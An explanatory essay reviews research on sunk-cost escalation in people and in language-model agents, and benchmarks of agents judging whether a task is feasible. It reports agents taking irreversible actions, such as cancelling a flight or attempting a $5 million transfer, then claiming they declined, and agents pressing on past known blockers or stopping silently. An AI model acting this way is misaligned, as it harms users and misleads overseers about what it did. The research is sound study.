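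The largest effect came from a story about an aircraft company. Some students read that, as the company's president, they had spent $10 million developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, a competitor began selling a faster and cheaper plane of the same kind. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the remaining 10% of the budget to finish. Other students read about the same competitor, but their company had spent nothing on such a plane, and an employee suggested using its last $1 million to build one. Of these 60 students, 10 agreed.

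A third exercise shows how easily these stories mislead. Students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend and expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. Of 61 students, 33 (54%) chose the $100 trip, which Arkes and Blumer attributed to its larger sunk cost. But when they told another group that a radio station was giving them one of the two trips for free, 44 of 86 (51%) still chose the $100 trip, even though they had no sunk cost. Many people may have taken the higher price as a sign of a better trip, despite being told they would enjoy it less.

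More recent evidence is mixed too. *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) describes an experiment in which people worked to earn a lottery and could then swap it for a plainly better one. 23% kept the one they had earned. Białek and colleagues cite a study by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same people showed a sunk-cost effect in hypothetical scenarios and the reverse in a behavioural task. The evidence is weaker for mental effort than for money. According to Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), direct replications of an early result on sunk effort failed, and researchers still dispute whether thinking hard about something makes people reluctant to drop it.

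### Competing explanations

The replications make self-justification harder to defend as the main explanation. In Dhanda and colleagues' results, people who had chosen the division themselves gave it $1.42 million more than people who hadn't when it was failing, and $2.47 million more when it was successful. The effect was larger for the successful division, even though people whose choice has turned out well have nothing to justify.

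*Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) offers an explanation that fits this pattern better. People who choose a division usually do so because they think it is the better one, while a group that inherits the choice includes some people who disagree with it. The choosers will therefore give the division more money on average, after good results as well as bad, even if nobody is protecting their self-image. If this is right, part of what looks like escalation is a difference of opinion that existed before anyone invested.

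Responsibility isn't necessary for escalation either. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) tested 257 undergraduates and found that personal responsibility and bad results both added to escalation, but that it could occur without them. When Arkes and Blumer retold the story of the plane about somebody else's company, 37 of 58 students, almost two-thirds, still advised finishing it, though this was fewer than when students imagined themselves as president. Joel Brockner's 1992 review of the field had already concluded that self-justification was one of several causes of escalation.

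Loss framing is a second possible explanation, and it doesn't depend on who made the decision. In prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge risks, people see outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. A customer who has already spent $120 on letters will feel another $60 less than the first $60, while recovering the deposit would wipe out the whole loss. Stopping also makes the loss certain, and people find certain losses especially unpleasant. The customer may therefore take a gamble they would have refused at the start.

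Arkes and Blumer think people find the loss so hard to accept because it looks like waste. In one of their stories, a person has bought two identical TV dinners, one for $3 and the other for $5, and can eat only one. Most of the students had no preference, but 21 would eat the $5 dinner and only 2 the $3 one. Aversion to waste can also stop people from spending when they should. In another story, a bankrupt competitor offers the owner of a printing company a superior press for $10,000. If the owner had recently bought delivery trucks, 49 of 64 students would take the offer. If the owner had recently bought a press, only 43 of 81 would, although the new one offered the same percentage improvement. Someone who has put a lot of work into letters might resist asking for the phone records, because a better method would make the letters look like a mistake.

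If losses drove escalation, larger losses should produce more of it, but the evidence for this is poor. The plane story doesn't separate spending from progress, because the company that has spent $9 million or more also has a nearly finished plane. Donald Conlon and Howard Garland varied the two separately in 1993 and found that people were more willing to invest when a project was nearer to completion, while the amount already spent made little difference. Being near the end is often a good reason to continue, because little remains to be paid. In the plane story, however, the remaining cost was about $1 million either way, so the students seem to have been attracted by finishing itself. This attraction is weaker in a dispute, because nobody knows how close fourteen letters have brought them to a refund. It may return once the case enters a process with numbered stages, such as an appeal.

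Some people persist because others are watching. Frederick Fox and Barry Staw tested this in 1979 by having business students play administrators whose policy was failing. The students committed more to the policy if the administrator's job was insecure or if superiors had opposed the policy from the start. Such persistence may be bad for the organisation but sensible for the administrator, who could lose the job by admitting the mistake.

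These causes can operate together, and the research doesn't establish how much each contributes in a given case. The broadest attempt to weigh them is a 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues, which grouped them into project, psychological, social and structural causes. Jackson and colleagues (2018) report that it covered more than 160 studies and found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more money or time. But combining studies can't separate causes that the original experiments didn't separate, such as large spending and near completion in the plane story.

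### When going on is rational

Michael Bowen objected in 1987 that many of the people in these experiments had made no error. In his view, they faced a dilemma, because their feedback was too ambiguous to show that their course was failing. Staw's students, for example, saw a division decline for five years after it received $10 million. That could mean the division was hopeless or that $10 million wasn't enough.

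Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999) tested Bowen's idea. Their participants repeatedly decided how much to spend on marketing a software product. At first, some received clear feedback and others received ambiguous feedback. Then the results turned bad for everyone. Those used to clear feedback did not escalate, while those used to ambiguous feedback did. This supports Bowen, but it doesn't settle whether the second group was being reasonable, because unclear results leave more room for both honest doubt and wishful thinking.

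Clear bad news can even make people less willing to continue. In 1990 Garland and two colleagues gave petroleum geologists scenarios in which a company had drilled varying numbers of dry wells. The more dry wells the company had drilled, the less willing the geologists were to pay for another and the lower they estimated the chance of finding oil. They treated the sunk cost as evidence, much as the agent in the deposit case should treat refusals.

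Past effort can also be evidence in favour of continuing. Someone who has waited a long time for a bus has more reason to expect it in the next few minutes than when they arrived, and Arkes and Blumer accept that continuing to wait is rational. In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010), Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon argue more generally that past investment often carries information about how likely the next step is to succeed. People may also have a reputation to protect, because others cooperate more readily with somebody known to finish what they start. Money or time spent on one project is no longer available for starting another, which can make the existing project the best remaining choice.

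These arguments apply to some of the famous results. Staw's students may have had good reasons for the division they picked, and five bad years may not have outweighed those reasons. Finishing the plane could also be rational, because a project that is 90% complete has fewer technical surprises left than one an employee has only suggested. Arkes and Blumer asked students to estimate each project's chance of financial success, and the average was 41% for the unfinished plane and 34% for the suggestion. If that difference is justified, it is a reason to prefer finishing, although seven percentage points hardly seem enough to raise agreement from 17% to 85%. If it isn't justified, the investment itself has made people more optimistic.

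Other experiments are much harder to explain as rational behaviour. The two TV dinners were identical, so the choice between them could not depend on information, reputation or a shortage of money, but this also meant that nobody lost anything by eating the $5 one. Ronayne and colleagues' lottery is better evidence because the people who refused to switch were worse off. Ronayne and colleagues attribute about a third of the effect to the endowment effect, valuing something more because one owns it, which leaves about two-thirds for other causes. The theatre experiment also excludes most rational explanations, since the discounts were random and saving $2 would barely change anyone's budget for a year. However, a large discount might have made a few buyers suspect that the season was unpopular.

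Professional basketball provides evidence from outside the laboratory. Staw and Ha Hoang found in 1995 that teams gave more playing time to players they had picked early in the draft, even after allowing for the players' performance. A team might reasonably do that if an early pick has promise that the statistics don't yet show. Colin Camerer and Roberto Weber re-examined the question in 1999 with controls for such explanations. They still found escalation, but less of it.

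These results suggest that some people give weight to sunk costs for no good reason, and that early studies made the tendency look stronger and more general than it is.

### What makes people stop

Knowing about sunk costs doesn't seem to be enough to stop people from being swayed by them. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip question to economics students whose textbook and lectures had covered sunk costs that semester, and their own professor handed it out in class. A third of them chose the $100 trip, about the same proportion as psychology students who had never taken economics. The question may partly measure how people interpret prices, so this is weak evidence about sunk costs in particular, but it doesn't support the idea that a warning would solve the problem.

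Budgets have a stronger effect. Chip Heath argued in 1995 that people set a mental budget for a project and compare their total spending with it. In his experiments, including one with real money, people tended to stop investing when the total reached what they stood to gain. Budgets kept them from spending endlessly, provided they had set one and could track the costs. Hours and goodwill are harder to track than money.

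But Heath's participants also stopped when the next investment was worth making. For example, a customer might have already spent $540 on letters when they find proof that is certain to win the $600. One more letter costs $60. If the customer looks at the total, they will see $600 spent to recover $600 and may decide not to bother, even though sending the letter would leave them $540 better off than stopping. The customer is giving weight to a sunk cost, as Dan did, but with the opposite result. A budget can therefore make people stop too early instead of too late.

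Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared several remedies in 1992. Their participants divided marketing money between two beers after the one they had first supported did badly. People put less money into the failing beer if they had set a minimum target beforehand and knew that missing it should lead to a change of course, or if they expected others to judge them on how they made the decision. People judged on the outcome have a motive to keep hoping for a recovery, whereas people judged on the process can get credit for a careful decision to withdraw. These two remedies weakened commitment, but the experiment measured only how much money people moved after one setback, so it does not show that they would leave a long dispute at the right time.

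In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997), William Boulding, Ruskin Morgan and Richard Staelin gave managers a simulated product launch that went badly, and found that they tended to stay with it. This tendency was weaker when managers committed in advance to a stopping rule, or when the later decision went to a manager who had not made the first one. A stopping rule has the advantage that people write it before they have anything to defend, but like any fixed cap, it doesn't adjust to good news that arrives later.

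Giving the decision to someone new is a practical way of asking what a second agent would do with the same file. The evidence that it helps is inconsistent. *An empirical test of Staw and Ross's prescriptions* (Barton, Duchon and Dunegan, 1989) found that separating the first decision from later ones helped only under certain conditions, and that reducing the risk attached to failure, another common recommendation, did not help. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an online record of replications, lists a 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt on whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation, and classes its result as mixed.

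A handover can fail in at least two ways. If people persist because they preferred the option all along, as Schulz-Hardt and colleagues argue, a successor who shares the preference will persist too, so picking a like-minded replacement changes very little. The successor may also inherit the sunk cost. Białek and colleagues cite research by Christopher Olivola in which people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake if someone else had put time, effort and money into it. The outsiders who advised finishing the plane had invested nothing themselves, but they knew what the company had spent. Someone who takes over the deposit dispute needs to know how many letters the company has refused and what reasons it gave, since both affect the chance that another letter will work. They don't need to know what those letters cost until they have decided whether to write another.

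## Whether language models escalate for the same reasons

Language models learn from text written by people, including people who couldn't give up on a bad project. A model might therefore have picked up Dan's habit of writing another letter because he has already written three. Unlike Dan, it might also persist because it reads the record of the agent's work so far before each step, and that record can shape the next step even if the model has no need to justify anything. A remedy for self-justification may therefore do nothing about the influence of a long record.

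### Staw's company, run by a model

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested OpenAI's model o4-mini on four versions of Staw's two-investment experiment, in 6,500 trials. The first version, which had 2,000 trials, stayed close to the original. The model chose which division received the first $10 million in half of these trials, and a predecessor had chosen in the other half. When the division then did badly, the model gave that division $4.65 million of the next $20 million if the model had made the first choice, and $5.18 million if the predecessor had. Divisions that had done well received about $14 million in either case.

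People in the 2025 replication of Staw's study gave a failing division more money if they had chosen it themselves, whereas the model gave $0.53 million less if it had made the choice. But when the model had made the first choice, Barkett and colleagues also told it that senior managers were watching and that its job depended on sound judgement. That warning, rather than responsibility for the first choice, may explain why it gave less.

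In the second version, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first investment in one division and now proposed either to stay with it or to switch. Barkett and colleagues labelled switching "rational" even when the division was recovering, which is when staying makes more sense. They report that the model supported escalation in 520 trials (26%), but in 492 of those the vice-president had proposed switching. Taken literally, the results mean that the model backed 86% of plans to leave a successful division and only 13% of plans to leave a failing one, the reverse of what it did with its own money. The only clear result is that it never endorsed a plan to put more money into a failing division.

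In the third version, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages before deciding what to do about a failing division. They escalated in 46.2% of trials when one copy had the final say and the other only advised, and in 99.2% when they were equals. This is the most striking result in the paper, but the figures behind it are inconsistent. The paper lists the average share of money given to the consumer division as 0.462 for the first group and 0.992 for the second, the same as the escalation rates, but 0.487 for both groups together. Since the groups were almost equal in size, the combined average should be about 0.73. Until someone repeats the experiment, the result justifies little more than testing pairs of agents before relying on them to correct each other.

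In the fourth version, the model played a finance executive who had championed one division for over twenty years. His stock options depended on that division, his job was at risk, and he was going through a divorce with a child's college fees to pay. The model gave the failing division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget. There was no comparison group without the personal troubles, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The stock options alone gave the character a selfish reason to keep funding the division, as job insecurity did for the administrators in Fox and Staw's experiment. The answers varied little. The reported quartiles imply that at least half of the 2,000 trials produced one of two figures, 64.61% or 83.60%. Repeating one prompt thousands of times measures precisely how one model responds to it, but reveals little about other prompts or models.

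### What a story about sunk costs can show

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model read about a struggling project, with or without a sentence about money already invested, and decided whether to continue it. Bose also varied whether the prompt named the psychological effect under study, whether the story was a textbook one or newly invented, and whether the model had an agreeable persona, a disagreeable one or none. The sentence about past investment made no difference in nine of the twelve combinations. In the other three, it changed the rate of continuing by less than two percentage points, compared with Bose's benchmark of about 35 points for people. An earlier study of eight models by Pagliaro, which Bose cites, also found weak or negligible effects.

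However, Bose's stories included statements that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, so the model had almost nothing to weigh. The experiment also used only one story of each kind. It shows that a model can disregard a sentence about past spending when the case for stopping is explicit, but most disputes would be a harder test.

Another of Bose's experiments shows a further weakness in stories like these. The same model saw several other participants give an obviously wrong answer to a question about line lengths. It never went along with them when the prompt called this a routine group task, but it conformed 83.3% of the time when the prompt called it a replication of Asch's conformity experiment, sometimes after stating the correct answer. A model trained on accounts of an experiment may produce the behaviour it has learned to expect from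 the participants. Similarly, o4-mini may have written what a desperate executive would do, without having any such tendency when it works as an agent.

A story also summarizes the past in a sentence or two, whereas an agent writing its fourteenth letter has pages of correspondence in its context. To test whether those pages affect whether it escalates, an experiment has to include them.

### Ten searches down a dead end

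Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, did this with agents that search for information. They built 200 small fictional worlds, each described in 19 to 29 short documents. In one, the agent has to find the organisation founded by the curator of an event called the Norwick Trials. A chain of four documents leads to the answer. Another chain is a dead end that runs through the event's organising committee to an unrelated company. The agent can make up to twelve tool calls, each to run a search or open a document.

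In some runs, Xiao and Yu filled the agent's record in advance with ten searches along the dead end, formatted as the agent's own tool calls and followed by the results the search tool would have returned. They then told the agent to continue from where it had left off. In the comparison runs, the ten searches concerned irrelevant documents from the same world. These neutral histories had the same number of steps and almost the same length, because a long record can impair a model whatever it contains. The planted searches did not count towards the twelve calls. Xiao and Yu recorded a switch if at least one of the agent's own searches returned mostly documents from the chain that leads to the answer.

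| Model | Switched after a neutral history | Switched after a dead-end history |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3-Next | 87.0% | 23.5% |

Eight of the nine models switched less often after a dead end. Ten fruitless searches are evidence that the answer lies elsewhere, so if anything they should have made switching more likely. The effect was small for most models but very large for Qwen3-Next, which already switched much less after two dead-end steps. Stronger models were not necessarily safer. Opus 5's switching rate fell by 15 points, more than twice the drop for Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company.

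Xiao and Yu then tested whether it matters who did the earlier work. They condensed the dead-end searches into a short summary and presented it to some agents as their own work so far and to others as a previous assistant's notes. If agents stayed on course to justify past effort, they should have switched less often after their own work. None of the ten models in this test showed a detectable difference. The largest gap was for Qwen3-Next, which switched eight points less often after someone else's work. That is the opposite of what self-justification would produce, but the gap could be due to chance.

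This part of the experiment is weaker than the first. The reported margins of error suggest that several models, including Opus 5, switched every time under both descriptions. If so, the test couldn't show whether ownership matters to those models. Xiao and Yu also didn't vary ownership with the full tool-call history, where the dead-end effect had appeared. In a further test, they had agents do the failing work themselves by rigging the first five searches to favour the dead end. Many runs finished before the agent made an unrigged search. Opus 5 almost always made one, and then switched 85% of the time, about as often as after the planted searches.

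The best reading of these results is that the record of failed work keeps the agent pursuing the dispute, whoever did the work. Dan would happily drop the dispute if a stranger had written the first three letters, but a model that reads a stranger's letters in its own context may continue them as readily as its own. Asking what a second agent would do with the same file is therefore less useful if that agent receives the whole transcript, which includes whatever kept the first agent going.

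### How old failures affect the next step

Other experiments show the same influence in different kinds of work. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) paused a small model, Qwen3-8B, partway through simulated household tasks and inserted failed actions and their error messages into its record. They left the simulated house and the number of remaining actions unchanged. Three inserted failures lowered the success rate by more than eight percentage points. Neutral text of the same length also lowered it, but across the experiments the failures lowered it by 1.9 to 3.8 points more. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes, and that larger models do this too.

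A model can repeat a user's errors as well as its own. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open-weight models answered multiple-choice science questions after seeing wrong answers from either the user or the model itself. More than 75% of their incorrect choices repeated a wrong answer already in the conversation. An error can still mislead a model that has recognized it. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), some models recovered after correctly judging an earlier draft to be wrong, but others, such as GPT-OSS-20B, still did much worse than if they had never seen the draft.

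*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) offers an explanation of why small models repeat a failed action. Gumaan measured how likely six small models were to choose a particular faulty tool call from four options, and found that the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54 after they saw that call fail. He then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't indicate whether the call had worked. Most of the increase remained, so the error message had little influence by comparison. About 83% of the increase came from having the wording of the call in the record, because language models tend to copy text they have just read.

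Those models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind commercial agents, so copying probably explains less of the escalation by stronger agents. Xiao and Yu's agents could stay on the dead end without copying a search word for word. A model can also infer from the record what the task is and which approach is under way, and an instruction to carry on may strengthen that inference. Thirteen letters arguing that the customer phoned in time make a fourteenth look like the natural next step, even if the company's refusals are also in the model's context.

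Early choices can also influence later ones even when there are no failures to copy. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose between two partners for fifty rounds. They usually settled on one within the first few rounds and stayed with it, even though it was often the worse partner. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models kept proposing experiments close to those already in their context, and stopped when the earlier experiments were removed.

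### How long models persist compared with people

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the persistence of language models and humans, using a game in which players fill fishing nets. Each net holds one kind of animal, and on each turn the player accepts an offer of crabs, octopuses or fish. Switching animals forfeits what is already in the net. The offers shift over time, so giving up a partly filled net is often the better move.

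The researchers scored each player by how much better switching had to be before the player was as likely to switch as to stay. A perfect player would score zero. A positive score means persisting too long, and a negative score means giving up too soon.

| Player | Advantage needed before switching | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
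| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | too few switches to calculate | fewer than people |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned its first choice of animal in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each. Centaur, a model trained to imitate participants in psychology experiments, gave up too readily. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to people, but its training data may have included the published human results. These models date from 2025, and later ones could behave differently. The game measures how long players persist, but not why. A person may keep choosing crabs because they are reluctant to waste half a net, while a model may do so because it is continuing a long run of the same choice.

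Agents can also stop too early. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to collect a set number of valid items from software repositories. Claude Code and Codex completed many of the tasks that asked for 50 items, but only three of nine in each condition when the target was 100. If agents had a strong and general tendency to keep going to justify past effort, it should have helped here, because the work they had done was useful and they only needed to do more of it.

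### Which human remedies carry over

Stopping rules and budgets set in advance should work well for language models too, because they stop an agent from sending a fourteenth letter whatever its reason. Judging people on how they made a decision is harder to transfer, because it relies on their concern for what others think. In Barkett and colleagues' study, an o4-mini responsible for the earlier decision cut its losses when told its job was at stake, but the same model put more money into a failing division when it had a whole career to protect. A developer gains little by giving a refund agent a reputation to defend or a record of never losing.

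Warnings have worked poorly on models, as they did on Arkes and Blumer's economics students. Telling Gumaan's small models not to repeat a failed call did not reduce repetition. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts meant to counter a group of judgement biases that includes sunk cost, and accuracy fell by 4.4%. The three models tested were older, and the figure doesn't separate sunk cost from the other biases.

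An instruction to do something specific can work better. This matters when persistence comes from a mistaken belief, as it does for Ben, who always thinks the company will pay. An agent can pick up such a belief from its principal. In Xiao and Yu's study, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell by 43.5 points when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, largely because its searches stopped turning up the opposing evidence. Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. An instruction to look for evidence against the leading answer raised Luna's accuracy by 30 points but lowered MiniMax M2.5's by 10.5. A developer could similarly tell a refund agent to look for evidence that the customer never made the phone call, provided they have tested the instruction on the model in use.

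The closest equivalent of a fresh decision-maker is the same model with a cleared context. Unlike a new manager, it remembers none of the earlier work. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) calculates that clearing the context before each of three attempts at a programming task would solve 21% more tasks than leaving the failed attempts in. But the calculation treats every fresh attempt as equally likely to succeed. In practice, a failed attempt is evidence that the task is hard, just as a refusal is evidence that the company won't pay.

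The results of actual restarts are less encouraging. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, discarded the conversation whenever a coding agent made three invalid tool calls in a row, but kept its edits to the code. None of 20 runs with these restarts succeeded, compared with one of 20 without them, and the average cost rose by 57%. The model had almost never solved these tasks, so there was little success to recover. Jain and Vedam also estimated the effect of starting again from the original code after 16 calls. The estimated success rate rose by two points for one model, Luna, because of a single failed run, and fell by 42 points for a DeepSeek model, because many of its successful runs needed more than 16 calls.

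Clearing a failed call from the record can bring the error back. When Gumaan deleted the failed call and let the model try again, the model repeated the call 2.6 times as often as when the failure stayed in the record, because it was back in the situation that had produced the mistake. Replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong worked much better, removing 76% of the increase in the tendency to repeat it. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports that some practitioners argue for keeping failed actions in the context so that the model can learn from them, while some systems clear old tool results to save space.

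Clearing an agent's context also leaves the outside world unchanged. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) had a model continue tasks in which another agent had entered a wrong value, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan. The model got 51% of the remaining entries right when given an uninformative note, and 66% when given a truthful note of the same length that identified the mistake and supplied the correct value. In other runs, the researchers altered the record to show that the agent had entered the correct value but left the wrong one in the plan, and the share fell from 50% to 44%. An agent handling a dispute will rarely have a note that contains the right answer, so it should expect a smaller benefit. It is easier to see how a false record would do harm, because if a summary wrongly lists the phone records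 as sent, the next agent has no reason to send them.

For the deposit dispute, the sensible way to hand over is to clear the agent's context and give it a short, accurate note. The note should list the refusals and the reasons for them, which a human successor would also need, and the evidence that the agent has not yet looked for. The old letters should stay in a file that the agent can consult. Bose's results suggest that telling a model how much was spent on the earlier effort does little harm, and the greater risk comes from having it read pages of failed argument.

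An agent's memory of earlier disputes needs the same care. Many agents store lessons from past tasks, and *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a bad lesson can keep affecting an agent even after the lesson is deleted. Suppose an agent wins one refund on its fifth letter and notes that companies give in if pressed. It then presses every company and fills its records with long letter campaigns, so if the note is deleted, it can draw the same lesson again from the records. The paper's method keeps the records of what happened, works out fresh guidance for each task and discards that guidance afterwards. It had the highest success rate of eight methods in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. Old campaigns can still influence the agent because their records remain, but the agent has a chance to notice how many of the other companies never paid.

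## Recognising an unattainable objective and the cost of pursuing it

To apply a stopping rule, the agent has to estimate whether it can still recover the deposit and what the attempt will cost. Suppose the company has refused twice, and the agent turns to the customer's card issuer. The issuer accepts disputes for up to 120 days after payment, but the customer paid 150 days ago, so the agent can't recover the deposit this way, however good the customer's case is.

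The agent could go wrong in three ways. It might overlook the deadline, which would be a mistake about feasibility, meaning whether it can properly achieve the objective with the means and permissions it has. It might find a slower route that is still open, such as a complaint to a trade association, but expect to fill in one form when there will be ten. That would be a failure of budget-awareness, the ability to estimate during a task what finishing will require and whether the agent can still finish. Or it might recognise that the deadline has passed but fail to act on that and file the dispute anyway. Researchers tested all three abilities in 2026 and found that agents that are good at one are often poor at another.

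### Why each impossible task needs a possible twin

An agent that refuses every task will never waste effort on an impossible one, so a fair test pairs each impossible task with a nearly identical possible one. For the card dispute, the possible task would be the same file with the payment made 100 days ago instead of 150. The agent passes only if it files the dispute at 100 days and does not file it at 150.

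*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks in which the agent should act in one version and refuse in the other. The agent works in a simulated environment with tools for tasks such as sending email or transferring money, and the two versions differ in a single detail of the request, the environment or the tools. An agent that always acts or always refuses fails every pair. An agent that acts with probability *p* regardless of the details gets both versions right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%.

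Of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, getting both versions of the task right in 59.5% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 followed at 59.4%, and the average was 45.7%. The models handled 80.6% of the possible tasks correctly but only 59.1% of the tasks they should have declined. If success on one version were unrelated to success on the other, the models would get about 48% of pairs right. The actual average is close to that, so being able to do a task didn't make a model any better at recognising when it should decline.

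The agent should decline some tasks that are possible but too unclear or too risky to carry out as they stand, and asking the user a question counts as a correct response. Liu and colleagues sort the reasons for holding back into eight scenarios. The agent can spot the first five in the table before it starts, while the last three emerge only as it works. The examples apply each scenario to the deposit dispute.

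| Scenario | Example from the deposit dispute | Pairs right, average of 17 models |
|---|---|---|
| Missing parameter | The customer has made two bookings and hasn't said which one to pursue | 51% |
| Ambiguous action | "Sort out the hall" could mean a refund or a new date | 39% |
| Conflicting constraints | The customer wants a written reply from the company but forbids any contact with it | 33% |
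| High stakes | The refund form also gives up every other claim against the company | 36% |
| Insufficient tools | The court takes only paper forms, and the agent cannot post letters | 67% |
| Tool failure | The customer's call log will not load | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | The call log and the company's records give different dates | 28% |
| Emergent risk | Disputing the charge turns out to cancel another booking | 55% |

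Models performed best when tools were missing and worst when evidence conflicted. That is a poor result for handling disputes, where conflicting evidence is normal. The benchmark's definition of a correct response also fits disputes least well in this scenario. An agent preparing a report from two contradictory files should stop and ask which is right, but in a dispute the other side's records are expected to disagree with the customer's, and part of the agent's job is to find out why.

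The newest models in this test were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released others, which won't necessarily do better. From one generation to the next, Claude and Gemini models improved mainly by declining more of the tasks they should decline, with gains of 13 and 22 points, but GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at declining.

### Knowing and going on anyway

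An agent that fails to decline may have missed the problem or noticed it and carried on. In the scenarios where the problem emerged during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the information that should have stopped the agent.

The most misleading outcome is what Liu and colleagues call post-hoc abstention, in which the agent takes the critical action, often an irreversible one, and then tells the user that it has declined. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which would have left the traveller without a seat. Post-hoc abstention occurred in only 2.6% of the runs in which the agent should have held back, but in about one in ten such runs for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on tasks that involved changing something. In the deposit dispute, the agent might accept a $200 offer in full settlement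 and then report that it had held off because the terms were unclear, leaving the customer still expecting $600.

In another 17.8% of runs, the agent took no forbidden action but didn't say that it had stopped or why. This does less harm, but a customer who hears nothing may miss the deadline for small-claims court.

The models also weren't noticeably more careful when a mistake would change something. They correctly declined 58.5% of the tasks that involved an action, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and 61.8% of those that asked only for information. Three models tried to transfer $5 million when they should have stopped, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

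*AGENTIC SELF-AWARENESS* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), a Salesforce study, more directly measured the gap between recognising a blocker and responding correctly to it. An agent running GPT-5.5 attempted 64 command-line tasks that each contained a blocker, such as a request to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the blocker in 54 tasks but responded correctly in only 26. A correct response meant formally abandoning the task for the right reason, without inventing a result. Stopping without filing the required notice also counted as a failure, so the agent knew about the problem and pressed on in at most 28 tasks.

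Chen and colleagues then tried to close the gap by changing the harness but not the model. Over eight rounds, an automated search proposed changes to the prompts and control flow and kept whichever version scored best. When the search rewarded only correct abandonment, the share of blocked command-line tasks handled correctly rose from 45.3% to 93.8%, but these were the same tasks the search had used for tuning. Chen and colleagues ran a separate search in the same way for retail tasks, in which the agent handles a shop's customer service, and tested the result on tasks that search had not used.

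| Harness | Impossible retail tasks handled correctly | Possible retail tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 of 32 | 19 of 32 |
| Tuned only to abandon blocked tasks | 8 of 32 | 9 of 32 |
| Tuned to abandon blocked tasks and finish the others | 10 of 32 | 19 of 32 |

Tuning an agent only to abandon impossible tasks cut its success on possible tasks from 59.4% to 28.1% and did not improve its results on new impossible tasks. Rewarding it both for completing possible tasks and for abandoning impossible ones avoided this drop, but the gain of two tasks out of 32 could easily be luck, since the agent attempted each task once. If a developer responds to complaints about pushy refund agents by rewarding them for giving up, the agents could recover half as many deposits and waste just as much time on hopeless claims.

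Agents did worst on blockers they could discover only after starting work. On new retail tasks of this kind, all three harnesses scored 0 out of 11, even under a more lenient rule that didn't require the right reason. In a dispute, the agent discovers most blockers this way, because it has to write to the company before it can learn why the company objects.

A simple remedy is to ask the agent once, in neutral terms, to reconsider. In the retail tasks, this corrected 57.9% of the wrong judgements about feasibility and made 2.5% of the right ones wrong. In the command-line tasks, it fixed none of the failed runs, and 13.1% of the runs that had abandoned the task no longer passed. The two sets of tasks were scored differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they show why a developer should test the question on the work the agent will do.

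### Missing tools and impossible plans

Writing impossible tasks by hand takes a lot of work, so Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, produced 1,036 of them automatically. They had three strong models solve ordinary tasks, noted which tools every successful run had used, and removed those tools. Human checkers reviewed 283 of these tasks and judged about 95% to be impossible.

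Nine models then had to judge whether each task was feasible before starting it. GPT-5.5 wrongly carried on with 23.5% of the impossible tasks, the lowest rate, and Qwen3.5-9B with 73.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed the most ordinary tasks but also carried on with 54.6% of the impossible ones. Runs that carried on used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as runs that stopped. Larger models weren't consistently better. Bigger Qwen3.5 models stopped more reliably, but the largest Llama 3.1 model did worse than the second largest because it kept suggesting alternatives instead of rejecting impossible tasks.

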